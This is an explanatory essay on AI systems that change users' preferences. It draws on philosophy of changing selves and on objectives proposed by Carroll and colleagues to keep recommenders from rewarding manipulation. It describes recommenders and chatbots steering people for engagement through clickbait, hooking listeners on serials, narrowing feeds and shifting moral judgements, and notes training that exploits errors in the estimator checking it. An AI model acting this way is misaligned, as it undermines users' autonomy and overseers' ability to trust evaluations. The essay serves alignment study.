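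One way to separate the two cases is to describe the outcome to people before they talk to the chatbot and ask them to rate it. A customer who needs 8K would be unhappy from the start with the idea of buying a television without it. Her later complaint applies the same standard to a fact she didn't know when she bought the television. The shopper with the small kitchen might say beforehand that an expensive 8K set would be a waste of money, then praise it a month later. If asked in advance, Alice might also have condemned the soothing that later satisfied her. For both the shopper and Alice, the standard seems to have changed.

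This comparison has weaknesses. People are often bad at imagining how an outcome will feel, so the shopper may have wanted 8K all along without knowing how much she would enjoy it. Even if her standard did change, the cause may have been seeing a friend's television rather than talking to the chatbot.

Waiting longer before asking users to rate advice lets more of its consequences appear, but it also gives the system more time to change the user. OpenAI's plan to measure long-term satisfaction has the same problem. Later ratings are most useful for advice that people can check against a fact, such as whether a flight exists, and least useful for advice about what to care about.

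### Keeping up with a changing society

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) examines how updating affects a whole population. It simulates 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant that keeps a running estimate of their values. The values that work best in society drift over time and sometimes jump. People learn from society and from their neighbours, but the assistant pulls them back towards their past values because its estimate is partly based on those values.

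For a single user in a steadily drifting society, the lag has a simple formula:

number of steps behind = (1/w)(1 + α/λ).

Here w is how strongly she learns from society, α is how strongly the assistant pulls her, and λ is how fast the assistant's estimate updates. With the simulation's standard settings (w = 0.05, α = 0.1, λ = 0.1), she is 40 steps behind, but would be only 20 behind if the assistant had no pull. Updating five times as fast reduces the lag to 24 steps. In the simulations, faster updating also shortened recovery after a sudden change in society.

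Tomašev and colleagues describe a *trust trap*, in which people keep relying on an assistant because it agrees with them, even though both are out of date. They also warn that rapid updating may make real systems swing back and forth.

However, the simulated assistant influences the user only by pulling her towards her past preferences. The pull disappears once its estimate catches up with her current ones, so faster updating is bound to help. An assistant that gained something by moving her towards a new preference would keep pulling her towards it however quickly it updated.

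The researchers also try an adaptive assistant that reduces its influence on a user whose values are far from those that currently work best in society. The simulation specifies which values work best, but a developer would have to decide which ones do.

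## Which of a person's changing preferences should count?

Aneri has two job offers, one from the police and one as a conservation officer. She values following rules slightly more than deciding things for herself. Police work would leave her almost nothing to decide, so with her present values she would find it frustrating. But people tend to take on values that suit their jobs, and after a few years in the police she would probably value conformity much more and be quite content. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, uses her case to ask which of her values she should choose by.

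Philosophers asked this question long before recommender systems existed. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) pointed out that a person's idea of a good life at one time may radically conflict with her idea of it at another. Developers face the same question whenever they can predict that a user will come to want something she doesn't want now.

### Letting one self decide

Under ordinary decision theory, Aneri should act on what she believes and values now. This leaves the decision to the person making it. Her present values can include caring about how she will feel later, but they don't have to. Pettigrew's brother, who hated broccoli, refused to learn to like it because he would then eat it, even though he would enjoy it by then.

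The joke works because he would enjoy the broccoli by then. He has always wanted to enjoy his food, and only the foods he enjoys would change. It is harder to find anything Aneri wants throughout, except perhaps to get whatever she prefers at the time. If that were all she wanted, she should welcome any change, however drastic, that made her values easier to satisfy. Pettigrew doubts that someone with this attitude could value anything.

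People sometimes let their earlier preferences overrule their later ones. Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them and drowning, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release. He knows that the song will distort his judgement and that he will be glad afterwards that he was tied up. The same reasoning justifies a gambler's decision to block betting sites before payday.

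The case for binding oneself is weaker when the change of mind might last. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will one day inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. He signs a document that will give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. But by the time he asks, he may have spent twenty years thinking about land reform. Her promise would hold him to his original plan whether he had learned something or merely grown selfish.

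Our verdicts on such cases may also depend on which preference we admire. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to effective charities, though he knows he won't want to give them the money once he retires. In the 2018 draft, the older Fernando wants to give it to his children. In the published book, he wants to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets, which makes it much easier to side with the younger man. In a review of the book, Burri (2022) imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will later want to give to charity. If earlier commitments bind regardless of their content, she can hold her older self to spending the money on portraits.

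Past desires that never became commitments seem to count even less. Blandine, another of Pettigrew's characters, wanted for years to play in a band, then lost interest and took up physics. If friends now invite her to join their band, it seems odd to say that she should join for the sake of her younger self. Yet Parfit showed that this is hard to explain, using the example of a would-be poet on whom Carroll and colleagues based Derek. The poet's desire to write wasn't conditional on his still having it later. If it stops counting just because he no longer has it, it is unclear why desires he doesn't have yet should count.

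Another approach is to ask what a person would want if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. This works well for mistakes, such as wanting a television because of a false claim about its resolution. But Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, argues that information won't settle every conflict. A bachelor who learns that he would dislike being married may stop wanting to marry. But if he thinks marriage is sacred whether or not he enjoys it, he may still want to marry, and his equally well-informed married self may still disagree. Defining the ideal self as someone who wants only what is truly desirable wouldn't help, because we would first have to work out what is truly desirable.

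### Weighing the selves together

Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. Each self scores an outcome, and she chooses by the weighted average:

value = w₁ × past score + w₂ × present score + w₃ × future score,

where the weights add up to 1. If she doesn't know what will happen, she uses only her present beliefs about how likely each outcome is. Pettigrew's reason for treating beliefs differently is that all her selves want true beliefs, and her present ones should already reflect what she knows about the others. Her selves don't share a single aim in the same way when it comes to values.

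Suppose Aneri's selves would give the two jobs these scores out of 10:

| | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Past Aneri | 3 | 8 |
| Present Aneri | 4 | 7 |
| Future Aneri, if her values change | 8 | 3 |
| Future Aneri, if her values stay the same | 4 | 7 |

In the first case, her values will change whichever job she takes, perhaps because she is moving to a very conventional town. If her past, present and future selves get equal weight, the conservation job wins by 6 to 5. If the future self gets 60% of the weight and the other two get 20% each, the police job wins by 6.2 to 4.8. When the past and present selves split the remaining weight equally, the police job wins once the future self's share passes about 44%.

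In Pettigrew's story, however, Aneri's values change only if she joins the police. If she takes the conservation job, her future self will score it at 7 rather than 3. With the same 60% weight on the future, conservation now scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.2. The police job scores higher only if the future self gets more than 80% of the weight. The conventional future self who would have been miserable in conservation no longer counts against that job, because that self will exist only if Aneri joins the police.

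A music service that could turn a listener into a devoted fan of a singer is in a similar position. The listener would be sorry to lose the singer's songs after becoming a fan, but won't miss them if the service never brings about that change.

Burri points out that Pettigrew's theory of rationality requires only that Aneri's weights add up to 1, so it can support either job. Pettigrew argues that it is reasonable to give more weight to selves who resemble the present one, which stops people from abandoning their values as soon as others would be easier to satisfy. But Burri notes that this supports Fernanda's portraits as much as Fernando's charities, and she thinks it is at least reasonable to give more weight to morally better preferences. Pettigrew would also give past selves some weight when a person now benefits from their sacrifices. If Blandine worked in bars for years to save money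 for the band, and those savings will pay for her physics degree, she may owe it to her younger self to give that old ambition some weight.

The scores also have to be on a common scale, because doubling one self's scores has the same effect on the comparison as doubling that self's weight relative to the others.

### When the choice decides who will judge it

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considers someone who will wish she were single if she marries and wish she were married if she stays single. She will be dissatisfied with either choice, so asking which life she will prefer doesn't help her decide.

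Bykvist proposes judging each possible life only by the preferences the person would have while living it. We compare how much the woman would like being married if she were married with how much she would like being single if she were single. Aneri would rate being a police officer 8 if she became one, and being a conservation officer 7 if she became one, so on this proposal she should join the police.

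Bykvist's view can recommend a life that a person would rank lower whichever life she led. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to marry. If she stays single, she will be indifferent to single life (0) and think marriage would be slightly worse (−2). If she marries, she will like being married (6) but think single life would be better still (8). She would prefer single life either way. Bykvist nevertheless concludes that marriage is better for her, because she would like being married and would be indifferent to being single.

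Carroll and colleagues used a similar pattern as an objection to real-time reward. On Bykvist's view, the influence could be good for the person if the scores measured how much each self liked her own life. But scores fitted to comparisons don't measure this, so a developer who has only comparisons can't tell which life is better for her on Bykvist's view.

His view also faces a more basic objection. *Well-Being, The Self, and Radical Change* (2019) criticises the idea that a person's best choice is the one that leads to the future with the most welfare for her, judged by what she is like in that future. Some radical changes seem good for people, but many don't, and this idea has trouble explaining the difference. Suppose a feed turns an ambitious mathematician into someone who watches quiz clips for ten hours a day. If she likes that life more than she would have liked mathematics, Bykvist's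 comparison favours the clips.

Bykvist could reply that he assumes a person's preferences are rational, autonomous and authentic, and that hers no longer are. To judge whether that is so, we need to know how she came to like the clips, and we can't tell that from her contentment.

### Wanting what is available

People often come to want what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster sees this as a problem because the fox's wish to avoid frustration changes his preference without his noticing. Deliberately training oneself to want less is different. If people's wants shrink unnoticed to fit their options, their satisfaction doesn't show that the options are good enough.

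Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues in reply that many such preferences are rational. Suppose a footballer whose knee injury ends her career comes to love coaching. It would be strange to tell her to distrust this preference because she formed it when she could no longer play. Bruckner's test is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. The footballer probably would, but the fox might not if he saw why he had changed his mind.

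But the same limits can shape what people endorse. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, care and obedience. A woman who grew up expecting to serve her brothers may still approve of serving them after careful reflection.

A narrowing feed produces a mild version of this problem. After a year in which his feed has hardly shown any documentaries, a man who used to watch them may say he doesn't miss them. He may have lost interest, or he may have adapted to what was on offer. Unlike the footballer's knee, his feed is easy to restore. If the platform offered documentaries again for a month and he went back to them, he had probably lost interest because they were missing. If he still ignored them, the cause would remain unclear, because a year without them might have changed his taste for good.

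### Preferences that nobody can assess in advance

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't make some choices by imagining how much they would value each outcome. Someone who has never had a child can't know what being a parent will be like for her. Becoming one may also change what she cares about, so she can't work out the value of parenthood by imagining it with her present values. Paul suggests that she decide instead based on whether she wants to discover who she would become.

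Pettigrew replies that a woman deciding whether to have a child can treat her future values as another uncertainty. Suppose the experience of people like her suggests a 70% chance that she would later score parenthood at 8 and a 30% chance that she would score it at 2. The expected score is 6.2, which she can compare with the score for remaining childless. Paul objects that someone who makes such an intimate decision from statistics about other people is no longer choosing authentically.

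Pettigrew's reply seems right about prediction. People learn something useful from parents before having children, even if they can't fully imagine the experience. But even with a perfect forecast, a person would still have to decide how much weight to give the preferences she would have as a parent. A large platform may be able to forecast such changes better than its users can, because it has data on many similar people who went through them. But the fact that those people were later content wouldn't justify causing the same change in someone who hasn't asked for it.

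### How the change came about

Another of Pettigrew's characters, Deborah, wants a baby but has a virus that would very probably cause a child conceived now to develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove that risk. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she wouldn't swap it for the healthy one she could have had. Her later gladness would be sincere, but it doesn't give her a good reason to conceive now.

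Pettigrew discusses a related worry, raised by Paul and Sunstein, about *nudges*, which steer people's decisions without forcing them. One test of a nudge is whether the person it steered approves of it. But if the nudge leads to an experience that changes her values, she may approve only because her values changed. As late as 2021, Pettigrew wrote in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers had hardly considered what changing values mean for autonomy.

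Ammann (2023), in *The Value Change Problem*, tries to judge the process of value change separately from the values it produces. Ammann calls a change *legitimate* if it came about in an acceptable way, much as an election can be legitimate whoever wins. On this view, AI systems should avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the distinction. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to jazz and going to concerts until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no particular opinion about jazz, but becomes obsessed with it within a few weeks after a recommender starts showing videos about it.

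Ammann provisionally judges a preference change by how far the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped at any time, whereas the cult undermined Elsa's ability to leave. Ammann finds Finley's case ambiguous. Finley didn't set out to change, and the recommender, which served the company's interests, may have encouraged compulsive viewing, but Finley faced nothing like the cult's pressure.

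Being able to stop can't always be essential, since Ulysses reasonably gave up that ability. But he made that choice before he heard the Sirens' song, and he gave up the ability only until his ship had passed them.

### Preferences about preferences

A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film and wish that he didn't. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that a recommender needs to learn these preferences because users welcome some of the changes it causes. Their example is a person who dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A food app that helped him like them would change his taste with his approval, while one that never showed him mushrooms would leave him with a taste he doesn't want.

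People also have preferences about how their preferences change. The mushroom hater might be happy to learn to like mushrooms through better recipes but object to an app that made him associate them with popularity. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender predict how an item would change a user and ask permission before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers. The recommender could also show the user what it has inferred about her preferences. If it has inferred from a few odd evenings that she loves 1970s musicals, she could say whether that is right, and if it isn't, the recommender could treat those evenings as an exception.

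Kanwal and Tran use "meta-preferences" differently, to mean five limits on how a system may influence people, such as not making factual errors worse. They set these limits themselves instead of learning them from users. One limit is that a person must not end up too dissatisfied with how things went. This limit has the same weakness as asking Deborah whether she is glad.

Education is a difficult test for both Ammann's standard and Ashton and Franklin's. A seven-year-old doesn't direct her schooling and can't leave. She may hate reading and have no wish to like it. Taken strictly, both standards would count against a teacher who gets her to love books, though most people would be grateful to that teacher. One could defend the teacher for making the girl more able to direct her own life later, but the standard would then have to consider where the change leads as well as how it happened.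 Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the changes an AI tutor causes in a pupil with those a human tutor would cause, instead of with no tutoring. This comparison is more realistic, but it assumes that human tutors' influence on pupils is generally acceptable.

Therapy seems like an easier case, because a client who wants to stop craving alcohol has asked for a change in what she wants. But therapy can also change aims that the client didn't ask to change. A man may ask for help becoming more confident so that he can impress his father, and end up no longer caring whether his father is impressed. Ammann's standard handles this case better than prior consent does, provided that he could question the direction at each session or leave. A therapy chatbot that makes him too dependent to stop fails that standard, even if he likes every conversation. Kanwal and Tran add that intervening in an addiction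 may protect a person's ability to run her own life, so a system doesn't necessarily respect her by leaving her alone.

Advertisers rarely ask people whether they would like to start wanting something. A person can easily ignore a poster for a car, and may even enjoy it. It is harder to defend an advertiser who works out when that person feels lonely and shows them the car each time. Labelling these adverts wouldn't necessarily make them acceptable since, according to Ashton and Franklin, people can be manipulated even when they know what is happening and how it works.

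If a user's feed narrows gradually, say by losing one documentary a week, he may never notice anything to correct, so being able to search for something else may give him less control than it seems to. Asking for his consent before each recommendation wouldn't help either, because each one changes him too little to give him a reason to refuse. He would need to see how the changes add up over time, for instance by comparing today's feed with last year's and being told what the platform expects him to watch next year. Both standards depend on his having this information.

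### When the meta-preferences change too

Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could get around their proposal by changing users' meta-preferences first. If it persuades a man that nobody should feel guilty about what they watch, he may allow it to show him things he would once have wanted it to hide, and it would then be following his meta-preferences exactly. They say nobody knows how easy this would be.

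They also claim that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, and cite Pettigrew's book in support. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But in his 2018 draft, Pettigrew stresses that the two levels often change together. Someone who prefers being child-free, and is glad she does, may become a parent who prefers being a parent and is glad of that. She endorses whichever preferences she has at the time, so her meta-preferences can't be used to choose between them.

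There is some evidence that chatbots can change the standards by which people judge. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which chatbots argued for stricter or more lenient moral judgements. Participants' judgements shifted, and the shifts were still present 14 days later. They may have faded after that, as the effects did in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments. The participants judged how immoral acts were and how much punishment the acts deserved, but not which changes in themselves they would accept. Someone can become stricter about lying without changing her mind about whether a chatbot should influence her.

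Asking about preferences one level higher doesn't give much protection. Pettigrew describes wishing that he preferred Handel to television talent shows, while also disliking the snobbery of that wish, which is a third-level preference. He thinks anything beyond the third level is rather far-fetched. A system that kept asking about higher-order preferences would soon reach questions that most people have no opinion on, and they might form one while answering.

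A developer could record a person's meta-preferences before she uses the system and never update them. But this would bring back lock-in, since she couldn't revise them even for good reasons. Alternatively, the system could accept a new meta-preference only if it came about in a way that her previous ones allowed. A person who trusts books but not advertising could then revise her standards after reading a book. However, many small, permitted revisions could still add up to a change she would have refused at the start, as happened with the narrowing feed. She could guard against this by asking to see her original answers every year, together with a record of what the system had shown her since.

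## Can an objective allow preference change without rewarding manipulation?

A good objective would let a listener discover jazz without rewarding the music service for turning her into the most profitable kind of listener. Carroll and colleagues compared eight candidate objectives on small examples, such as one about a user named Bob and conspiracy videos. Four of the objectives (real-time, initial, final and myopic reward) can each make it optimal to change a person in ways she would object to. The other four rely on the preferences she would have had without the system's influence, on preferences that somebody has chosen as the right ones, or on agreement between all her possible selves.

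### Preferences the person would have had anyway

*Natural-shifts reward* scores each step by the preferences the person might have had by then if the system had done nothing. Several outcomes are usually possible, so it weights each cognitive state θ by its probability under the inaction policy:

score for step t = sum over all θ of P(θ at step t | inaction) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Suppose a listener has a 30% chance of loving jazz by June if the service leaves her alone. She would score a jazz track at 10 if she loved jazz and at 2 if she didn't. The service's reward for playing one in June is the average over the preferences she might have had if left alone, which is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. It would get the same 4.4 if it had already turned her into a jazz lover, so it gains nothing by converting her. Unlike initial reward, this score also allows for changes in her preferences since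 January.

But ignoring the changed person's scores also means ignoring her complaints. In the clickbait example, a trusting reader scored honest headlines at 5 and misleading ones at 8. Without clickbait she would have gone on trusting the service, so natural-shifts reward scores every headline as a trusting reader would. The best policy under this objective is to mislead her every time, even after she has lost her trust. Derek would have kept his ambition to be a poet if left alone, so the best policy is to keep him writing poetry he hates. The objective also doesn't favor helping people change for the better. Diana would have stayed tired on her sofa without her trainer, so the trainer's best policy is to leave her there.

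*Constrained real-time reward* rules influence out directly. It scores each step by the person's current preferences, but allows only policies that satisfy

P(sequence of cognitive states | policy) = P(sequence of cognitive states | inaction)

for every possible sequence. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, a policy that meets this condition has no influence. In most of their examples, only inaction meets it. On a real platform almost anything a person watches will change her slightly, so an exact match would forbid nearly everything.

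The condition also applies to probabilities, not to individuals. Suppose 30 out of 100 similar listeners would have come to love jazz anyway. A service could in principle keep those 30 away from jazz and lead 30 others who had started buying concert tickets to love it instead. The probabilities would still match, although the service would have changed 60 people's tastes.

### Choosing one self as the authority

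*Privileged reward* scores everything with a single reward function, R_θ*. The developer might choose energetic Diana's reward function, because she seems to know best what is good for Diana. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) is a more ambitious version, based on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Methods that try to correct human feedback for cognitive biases have a similar aim.

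Carroll and colleagues have no problem with this objective if somebody can find a reward function that leads to good behaviour. But the examples of Bob and Diana show that someone has to choose the reward function case by case, and even the preferences of a well-chosen self can cause trouble, as Derek's original ambition did.

They also point out that any fixed mixture of reward functions is itself a privileged reward. Developers who train a chatbot on ratings from many people in many moods therefore privilege a mixture that nobody chose to treat as authoritative.

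### Acting only when every self agrees

The fourth objective, *ParetoUD*, avoids choosing between selves by giving each of them a veto. UD stands for *unambiguous desirability*. A policy has this property if

total score by R_θ under the policy ≥ total score by R_θ under inaction

for every reachable θ. Among the policies that pass, the system must use one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. Each self compares only its own scores, so the selves don't need a common scale. Doubling all of altered Bob's scores would change nothing.

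Bob's example shows how little this can permit. Suppose the system runs for H steps and shows conspiracy videos on n of them. Original Bob scores inaction at 10 and a conspiracy video at −100, so his total is

10(H − n) − 100n = 10H − 110n.

Inaction gives Bob 10H, so the policy passes his test only if n is zero. Altered Bob would gain 200 points from each video, but that can't outweigh the veto, so inaction is the only policy left. Because Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, her trainer can never nudge her either.

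The table shows the best policy under each objective in four of the examples. For privileged reward, it assumes that the developers chose the person's original self.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-shifts reward | Leave him alone | Push him to write | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Honest news | Leave her alone |
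| Privileged reward | Leave him alone | Push him to write | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Honest news | Leave her alone |

ParetoUD can permit action if the selves agree that doing nothing is worst. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each of her possible future selves would prefer her own career, but would rather Taylor had picked the other one than stayed undecided. ParetoUD therefore permits an assistant to persuade her to become either. It doesn't determine which, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that voting theory might help to divide the gains fairly between selves.

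Requiring unanimity doesn't rule out every dubious kind of influence, either. In one example, a man wants to drink two units of water but will do so only if the system makes him anxious. Carroll and colleagues list making him anxious as an optimal policy even under ParetoUD, because each version of him would rather drink two units than one, though they are unsure whether the policy is acceptable. The anxious man suffers from his anxiety, but he scores both policies as an anxious man, so the suffering lowers both totals equally, and no version's comparison includes the harm of becoming anxious.

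A more capable system could also be more restricted. The better it is at changing people, the more cognitive states it can lead them into, and the person in any of those states can veto an action. A real person would probably object to almost any useful action from at least one reachable state. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action can pass the test, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That seems reasonable for a video feed but too strict for a personal trainer.

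### Estimating how a recommender would change people

All four objectives assume that developers know a person's possible reward functions, and most also require a forecast of how she would change with or without the system. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate such changes from the records platforms already keep of what each user saw and chose.

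The method begins with a *choice model*, an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. One list of numbers describes each item, another describes the user's preferences, and combining them gives the item's value to her. Her chance of choosing an item is proportional to how common it is in the selection multiplied by exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably she picks what she likes best. For two equally common items, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with the scores multiplied by β. If their values differ by 1, raising β from 1 to 4 raises her chance of picking the better item from 73% to 98%.

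The method then has three steps:

1. A neural network reads what a user has seen and chosen so far, and assigns a probability to each set of preferences she might have next.
2. The choice model converts these probabilities into a prediction of what she will choose from the next selection.
3. Training adjusts the network to make her actual choices more probable.

For example, the network might assign a 60% chance that a listener prefers jazz and a 40% chance that she prefers pop. If a jazz lover would choose a certain track 90% of the time and a pop lover 20% of the time, the predicted chance that she chooses it is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%. If she keeps choosing jazz, training will raise the predicted probability of a jazz preference for listeners with histories like hers.

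To forecast how a new recommender would affect a user's preferences, the developer has it choose a set of items, simulates her choice from them, adds both to her history and repeats the process. By averaging many runs, the developer can see how her preferences would probably change without having her use the new system. The network has to make predictions for histories the old recommender never produced, so the forecast is more trustworthy if the data come from many different recommenders.

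Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They trained the network on three quarters of 10,000 ten-step histories. On the rest, it estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the exact rules for how the users changed. It also did well with a somewhat inaccurate choice model, and it correctly predicted how a group of users would drift overall under a recommender they had not yet used.

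A worse choice model also predicted the users' choices less accurately, a warning sign that a platform could observe in real data. But accurate predictions don't guarantee that the estimated preferences are right. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, so the choice model has to assume how preferences lead to choices.

### Penalising the shift

To judge a forecast shift, the researchers needed a baseline. Ideally, this would be how a user's preferences would develop if she could see everything in the catalogue and choose freely. Nobody can collect that data, so they used the changes that occur under a recommender that picks items at random, which they called *natural preference shifts*.

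They then trained recommenders on a penalised objective, which scores each item a user chooses three times:

value by her current preferences + ν₁ × value by her initial preferences + ν₂ × value by the preferences she would have had with random recommendations.

The objective combines real-time, initial and natural-shifts reward, which the researchers describe as hedging their bets. It acts as a penalty because the system scores lower when it changes a user's preferences and then recommends items she wouldn't have liked under her initial preferences or the ones she would have developed naturally. The researchers weighted all three terms equally by setting ν₁ and ν₂ to 1.

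The earlier audio app example shows how much protection this gives. A song always held a listener for 10 minutes, while an episode of the serial held a newcomer for 2 minutes and a hooked listener for 30. If these minutes are the scores, and random recommendations wouldn't have hooked the newcomer, a song scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Her first episode scores 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and each later one scores 30 + 2 + 2 = 34. Hooking her loses 24 points once and gains 4 points on every later step, so it increases the total if training adds up the scores over more than 7 recommendations. Without the penalty, hooking her increased the total from the second recommendation onward.

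So equal weights reduce this incentive without removing it. If the developers doubled ν₁ and ν₂, a song would score 50 and a later episode only 38, so hooking her would never be worthwhile. Weights that suit this app might be too weak or needlessly strict for another.

The random recommender, which is meant to be a neutral comparison, can also cause the preference change. If half the app's catalogue consists of episodes, random recommendations will soon hook the listener too. The objective will then count her craving as natural and score each later episode at 30 + 2 + 30 = 62. Whoever stocks the catalogue therefore strongly influences which tastes count as natural.

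### What happened in the simulation

Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that a recommender would benefit from changing users' preferences. Each preference was an angle on a circle, and all users started close to 130°. Users chose more predictably around 80° and 270°, so a recommender that moved them there could get more engagement afterwards. Users also tended to drift towards preferences that the content they expected to see would easily satisfy.

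In the first experiment, the researchers trained the recommenders directly on these users and scored them with the users' true preferences, a so-called oracle test that avoids errors from the neural network. They trained myopic recommenders and long-horizon ones, with and without the penalty terms. The table gives the average total for each:

| Items scored by | Myopic, unpenalised | Long-horizon, unpenalised | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
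|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, long-horizon training produced the most engagement but did worst on the other two measures. It drove users to a narrow range of preferences, where they happily chose items that would have had negative value to them under the preferences they would otherwise have had. The myopic recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less strongly.

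The penalty raised the combined score of long-horizon training from 6.33 to 16.05. This score is the sum of the three terms the penalised system was trained on, so the rise mostly shows that training worked and isn't independent evidence that users were better off. The drop in engagement is more informative. Engagement was about 30% lower than under unpenalised long-horizon training, but only 8% lower than under the ordinary myopic recommender. A company that already uses a myopic system might tolerate an 8% drop.

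The penalised long-horizon system also shows a hint of lock-in. Users' preferences had shifted somewhat, and its recommendations were worth 6.21 by their initial preferences but only 5.28 by their current ones. This isn't surprising, since a third of the weight was on initial preferences.

In practice, a platform would have to use the neural network both to simulate users during training and to measure the shifts, and the researchers tested this too. The penalised long-horizon system trained on simulated choices scored 15.52 by the users' true preferences, nearly as much as before, and the network's estimate was close, at 15.15. But the network's estimates for the unpenalised system were far too high. It put the combined score at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36, and the recommendations' value by the random-recommender standard at 1.48, when the true figure was −1.83.

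The network still ranked the two systems correctly, so a platform choosing between them would have picked the penalised one. A platform that tested only the unpenalised system would have been wrongly reassured. One likely reason for the error is that long-horizon training produced behaviour that exploited the network's mistakes or took users into situations the data hardly covered, which would make the check least reliable for the systems that most need it.

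Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real people's preferences are more complicated than those of their simulated users, and also depend on beliefs about the world. The simulated preferences describe only what a user would choose at that moment, so they can't represent someone who watches a lot of clips and wishes she didn't. Testing the method on real users would also be harder, because nobody could look up their true preferences to see whether the estimates were right. A platform could at least check whether the method predicts what people choose under a recommender they haven't used before.

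### Removing the incentive or stopping the change

In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar and others proposed a different approach, called *path-specific objectives*. A recommendation can increase later listening by leading the listener to something she already enjoys or by changing what she enjoys. A path-specific objective rewards only the first effect, because it scores later items with the preferences she would have had without the recommendation. Carroll and colleagues classify it as a form of natural-shifts reward.

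For the audio app, every episode would then score 2, as it would for a newcomer, and every song would score 10. Hooking the listener would never increase the total, however long the training horizon. The equally weighted penalty couldn't achieve this, because it still counted the 30 minutes a hooked listener spends on each episode.

But removing the incentive doesn't protect a user from accidental changes. If a newcomer spent 12 minutes on an episode instead of 2, the app would recommend nothing but episodes and hook her as a side effect. A path-specific objective gives the app no reason to avoid this, whereas a large enough penalty on the change would. According to Carroll and colleagues, the approach assumes that accidental changes tend to be milder than changes a system gains from, a condition that Farquhar and others call *stability*. Their own simulated recommender didn't meet it.

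Dean and Morgenstern, also in 2022, proposed aiming for *preference stationarity*, or keeping preferences where they are. This guards against accidental changes as well as profitable ones, but it doesn't allow for changes the system didn't cause. If a listener who prefers pop joins a band and starts to prefer jazz, a service with this objective would need to play her more pop until she changed back. The 2022 recommender study considered a penalty based only on initial preferences and called it very crude for this reason.

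Stationarity requires only a measurement of a user's current preferences, not a forecast of how they would have changed without the service. That makes it easier to apply, but its effect depends heavily on when the platform measures them. A platform that measured a user's preferences after ten years of recommendations would preserve whatever changes those recommendations had caused.

### A budget for influence

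Constrained real-time reward allows no influence, and ParetoUD allows only influence that no self objects to. Kanwal and Tran's proposal, *Constructive Alignment*, instead permits limited influence. The system maximises an estimate of a person's well-being over a whole period, but only with policies that respect the proposal's five limits on influence.

The model separates beliefs from preferences, so an assistant that convinced Alice that burgers are healthy would violate the limit on worsening factual errors even if her taste stayed the same. It also separates what the algorithm does, such as choosing a video, from how the designers present it, such as with autoplay. This could help show whether a change came from the recommendations or from how they were presented.

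Another limit bars a system from causing too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. By itself, this limit could favour the assistant that soothed Alice until she ate burgers without guilt, because giving up her diet ended the conflict between her diet and her appetite. A further limit requires the system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. This might protect Alice for a while, but not once she sounds certain.

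The limit that addresses such changes directly is the influence budget. At each step t, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under a baseline policy:

gap(t) = distance between expected preferences with the system and with the baseline.

They then impose two conditions:

gap(0) + gap(1) + … + gap(T) ≤ B

gap(t) ≤ δ_max at every step.

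B is the total budget. The second condition is described as a limit on how fast preferences may change, but as written it limits how far they may be from the baseline. Suppose a listener's liking for jazz would stay at 2 out of 10 without the system, and δ_max is 1. A service that raises it to 3 overnight stays within the limit. One that raises it by 0.2 points each week breaks the limit in the sixth week, even though the change is slow enough for her to notice and object. To limit speed, the condition would have to cap how much the distance from the baseline can grow from one step to the next.

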